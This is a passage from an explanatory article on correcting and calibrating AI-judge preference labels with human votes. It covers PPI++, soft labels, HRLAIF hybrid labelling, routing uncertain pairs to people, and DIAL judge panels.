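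Results on real votes are similarly modest. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using 414 to 494 human votes per rival and treating only a tenth of them as known. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, intervals from the raw verdicts never contained it. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the win-rate correction. But the 41 to 49 known human votes alone would give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added little precision.

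PPI assumes that the human-labeled sample is random. Suppose the human labels come from an earlier batch in which people preferred X 70% of the time, and the judge has the same q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.70 on both batches. The judge would have reported 72% on the earlier batch, which is 2 points too high. Subtracting those 2 points from the 60% it reports on the new batch gives 58%, although the true rate is 50%. The win-rate correction still gives 50% because the error rates have not changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. PPI++ is the better choice when the evaluator can draw a fresh random sample, though it can also fail with a very weak judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

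Some evaluation platforms choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes, so their samples aren't random either. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings built from such samples.

### From corrected averages to better labels

These methods correct a win rate but leave each label unchanged. A developer can also use the audit to turn hard labels into soft ones, by measuring how often people agree with each verdict. In the running example, people prefer X on 450 of the 600 pairs where the judge picks X, and on 50 of the 400 where it picks Y. The soft label for X is therefore 0.75 when the judge picks X and 0.125 when it picks Y.

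Now suppose X stands for the longer response in each pair rather than for a system. The judge prefers the longer response 60% of the time and people prefer it 50%, but the new labels average exactly 0.50, so the average no longer has the length bias. Biases towards other features would remain.

A developer can also change how the judge labels the tasks on which it does badly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, a study from Tencent, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label responses to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. The judge reasoned first, scored both responses in each order, and preferred the one with the higher average. The researchers then had people check 500 pairs from each main category, leaving ties out of the accuracy:

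| Type of prompt | Basic labelling | Hybrid labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Other tasks | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

The basic judge was no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. It tended to prefer detailed, well-presented responses, even when the answer was wrong.

Li, Xiao and colleagues used hybrid labelling only for mathematics and multiple choice. The judge first compares each response's final answer with a known correct answer. A correct response beats a wrong one, and two wrong responses count as a tie that has no effect on training. If both are correct, the judge compares their reasoning. Despite its name, the method doesn't mix human and AI labels. For a prompt with nine responses, or 36 pairs, it raised the labelling cost from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Human labels for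 those pairs would have cost about ¥227 at the study's price of ¥6.3 per pair, though the figure in the paper is about ¥150.

The researchers trained one model on each set of labels and had people assess both on 240 prompts. Both models won more comparisons than the starting model. However, the share of satisfactory responses fell by 4.6 points (11 prompts) with basic labels, because some answers had become less correct, and rose by 2.1 points (five prompts) with hybrid labels. These changes are small, and the hybrid model also trained on about 1,000 extra pairs that taught it to avoid harmful answers, so better labelling may not explain the whole difference. Current judges also recognise correct answers far more reliably than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The "other tasks", such as summarisation and reading comprehension, stayed at 57% because the hybrid method was not applied to them.

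### Sending uncertain pairs to people

When no answer key exists, a developer can have people label the pairs on which the judge is least confident, such as those where its verdict changes when the order of the responses is swapped. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of 8,000 confident pairs and 60% of 2,000 uncertain ones, or 84% overall. If people are right on 85% of pairs in both groups, replacing the judge's labels on the 2,000 uncertain pairs raises overall accuracy to 89%. Replacing 2,000 labels at random would raise it to only about 84.2%.

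The gain depends on people finding the judge's uncertain pairs easier than the judge does. Many of these pairs are close in quality, so people may find them hard too. If people were right on only 65% of them, overall accuracy would rise by one point. People also never see the errors the judge makes with confidence, and a steady preference for long or familiar text often produces such errors.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* tries to predict the errors more directly. It trains a classifier to recognise comparisons on which the judge and people are likely to agree, and discards the judge's labels for the rest. In principle, a developer could have people label the rest instead. The classifier could also catch some errors the judge makes with high confidence, if similar errors appear in its human-labelled training data.

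If people label only the pairs the judge is uncertain about, the judge looks less accurate than it is. A developer can correct for this by having people also label a random sample of the confident pairs, then weighting each label by one over its pair's chance of selection. If people label every uncertain pair and 5% of the confident ones, each labeled confident pair counts 20 times.

### Panels of judges

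Several judges can vote on each pair. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right on 89.6% of pairs. If instead all three make the same error on 10% of pairs and err independently on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right on only 87%. Adding more judges that share the error cannot raise this above 90%. The judges also agree on every pair where they share the error, so a developer who sends only disagreements to people would never find it.

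DIAL, Cai and colleagues' method for separating order effects from preferences, also uses human votes to calibrate a panel of AI judges. It first combines the judges' preferences into a consensus score for each competing system. The simplest version assumes that the human score is this consensus score multiplied by a constant, so the human votes have to determine only one number, instead of the 19 needed to rank 20 systems without the judges.

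Combining AI labels with human votes helps most when human votes are scarce. With few votes, a system may win all its comparisons, which leaves it without a finite score. On Chatbot Arena, human votes alone reliably produced finite scores only from 800 comparisons upwards, while DIAL with 21 judges closely matched the held-out human ranking with fewer. Above 800, the benefit was small. Another calibration method, which stayed within 0.013 of DIAL in Kendall's tau, beat human votes alone by 0.017 to 0.056. With 20 systems, that means ordering about two to five more of the 190 pairs correctly.

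Multiplying every score by the same positive constant can't change the ranking, so any error the judges share in ordering the systems survives however many people vote. Cai and colleagues work out when this outweighs the benefit. Let N be the number of systems, n the number of human comparisons, and d the number of values that calibration has to estimate. Let Δ be the extra loss in predicting human votes that remains even with the best calibration of the judges' scores. The expected extra loss is then approximately

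(N − 1)/(2n) from human votes alone

Δ + d/(2n) from calibrated judges

Relying on the judges therefore stops helping once n exceeds (N − 1 − d)/(2Δ). With 20 systems and d = 1, the limit is 9/Δ. Predicting a 57% win rate where people are evenly split raises the loss by about 0.01. If the judges' shared error raises it by that much on average, human votes alone predict better after about 900 comparisons. If the increase is a tenth as large, the limit is 9,000. The calculation assumes that the judges' consensus is known exactly, so the limit would be lower with few judge verdicts.

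An adaptive version of DIAL lets human votes change the consensus. It gives the judges the weight that it estimates would best predict a human vote left out of the fit. When Cai and colleagues limited the data to 2,000 judge verdicts, extra human votes improved the adaptive version but barely improved the fixed one. Smaller panels saved about as many human labels as the full set of 21 judges, so adding more judges is not necessarily worth the cost. Cai and colleagues also found subgroups for which a single overall calibration failed, which is another reason to audit each type of prompt separately.
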